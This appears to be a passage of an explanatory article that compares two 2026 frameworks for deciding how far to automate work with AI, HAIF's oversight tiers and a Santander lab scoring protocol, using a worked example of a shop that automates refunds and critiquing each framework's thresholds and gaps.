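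A better default in this case is to continue the medicine for a short time. Utah already allows pharmacists to provide an emergency supply of many medicines without a doctor's authorisation, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. That would often give the patient enough time to reach a doctor, but it would be wrong for someone who was already bleeding.

### One refund, two frameworks

Two frameworks are meant to turn conditions like these into a procedure that an organisation can follow. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) provides a table for teams that work with AI. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) provides a scoring protocol developed at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander.

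Bara rates a task on four things: how well defined it is, how easily somebody can check the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI has performed on this kind of task before. A table then assigns the task to one of four tiers or bars AI from it. In tier 1, AI only assists a person. In tier 2, a person reviews everything before it takes effect. In tier 3, the AI acts and a person checks a sample afterwards. In tier 4, people only monitor the AI's limits and carry out occasional audits.

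The shop's refunds are well defined and easy to check, and a €200 mistake seems to fit Bara's description of medium harm. The tier then depends on the AI's record:

| The AI's record on refunds | Tier |
|---|---|
| Unproven | 1, as a trial |
| Emerging | The table has no entry for a task this well defined and easy to check |
| Established | 2 |
| Mature | 3 |

An AI has to spend at least three work cycles in tier 1 and five in tier 2, so with two-week cycles it could reach tier 3 after 16 weeks. A serious error sends it back down immediately. It makes sense for promotion to be slower than demotion, because giving an AI too much authority can do more damage than waiting a few weeks.

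Bara suggests starting tier 3 with a 20% sample. For 1,000 requests, that means 200 reviews, which would include only about ten of the 50 difficult requests and would happen after the shop had paid. The deferral rule would send all 50 to staff before payment. The sample is still useful for measuring the AI's error rate, so the shop would do best to combine the deferral rule with a smaller random sample.

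Rodríguez Arias and colleagues first require a saving of at least 15%. They then score four risks from 0 to 1: loss of expertise, loss of resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust among customers and staff. A score of 0.70 or more on any one risk, or a weighted average of 0.60 or more, rules out full automation.

In the refund example, suppose the shop is in Spain and has ten refund staff, whose job takes a month to learn. The rules are well documented, 10% of requests are exceptions, and staff could take over if the program failed. Customers write by email, and no regulator requires a human decision. With these and similar assumptions for the remaining inputs, the protocol's formulas give the following scores.

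| Check | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Saving, if the cost per request falls from €4 to €0.50 | 87.5% | At least 15% |
| Loss of expertise | 0.08 | Below 0.70 |
| Loss of resilience | 0.25 | Below 0.70 |
| Exposure to regulation | 0.16 | Below 0.70 |
| Damage to trust | 0.18 | Below 0.70 |
| Weighted average | 0.16 | Below 0.60 |

The weighted average is 0.30 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.18, which gives the result "automate", with a new assessment every three months. Under Bara's table, a new AI would only assist staff with the same refunds.

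The two frameworks give different answers because the protocol has no input for how often the AI is wrong. The shop could include the cost of mistakes in the first check, but the protocol does not require it. With that cost included, an AI that got 5% of requests wrong would cost €10.50 per request, compared with €6 for staff, and would fail the first check.

One of the resilience inputs also seems to work backwards. If refund staff currently detect new kinds of fraud, the risk of automating their job should be higher, but in the formula it is lower. The resilience score is 0.25 if they detect new frauds and 0.42 if they don't.

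The protocol does cover a risk that Bara's table and the deferral rule leave out. Even if each step in a process is safe to automate, automating all of them may leave nobody who can run the process by hand. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues therefore issue a warning if steps that make up at least 80% of the working time are fully automated. The warning does not apply if regulation requires a person at some step. This exception is questionable, because a legal requirement does not ensure that the person is still paying attention or knows how to do the job.

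Neither framework bases its thresholds on data about outcomes. Bara describes the numbers of cycles and the sampling rates as reasoned estimates that still need calibration. Experts at Santander's laboratory agreed on the weights and limits, drawing on earlier research and regulation. A study comparing the protocol's results with past automation decisions was under way but had produced no results. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues found that their example decisions would stay the same if the deciding limit rose by 14%, but this shows only that those examples were not close to the limit.

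The 3% limit for refunds is also invented, but the shop could replace it with a measured one. Its accounts would show what mistakes and reviews cost. To get a first estimate of the staff's error rate, the shop could have two employees independently review the same random sample of requests, then investigate the ones on which they disagreed. It would still have to look for mistakes that both employees made.
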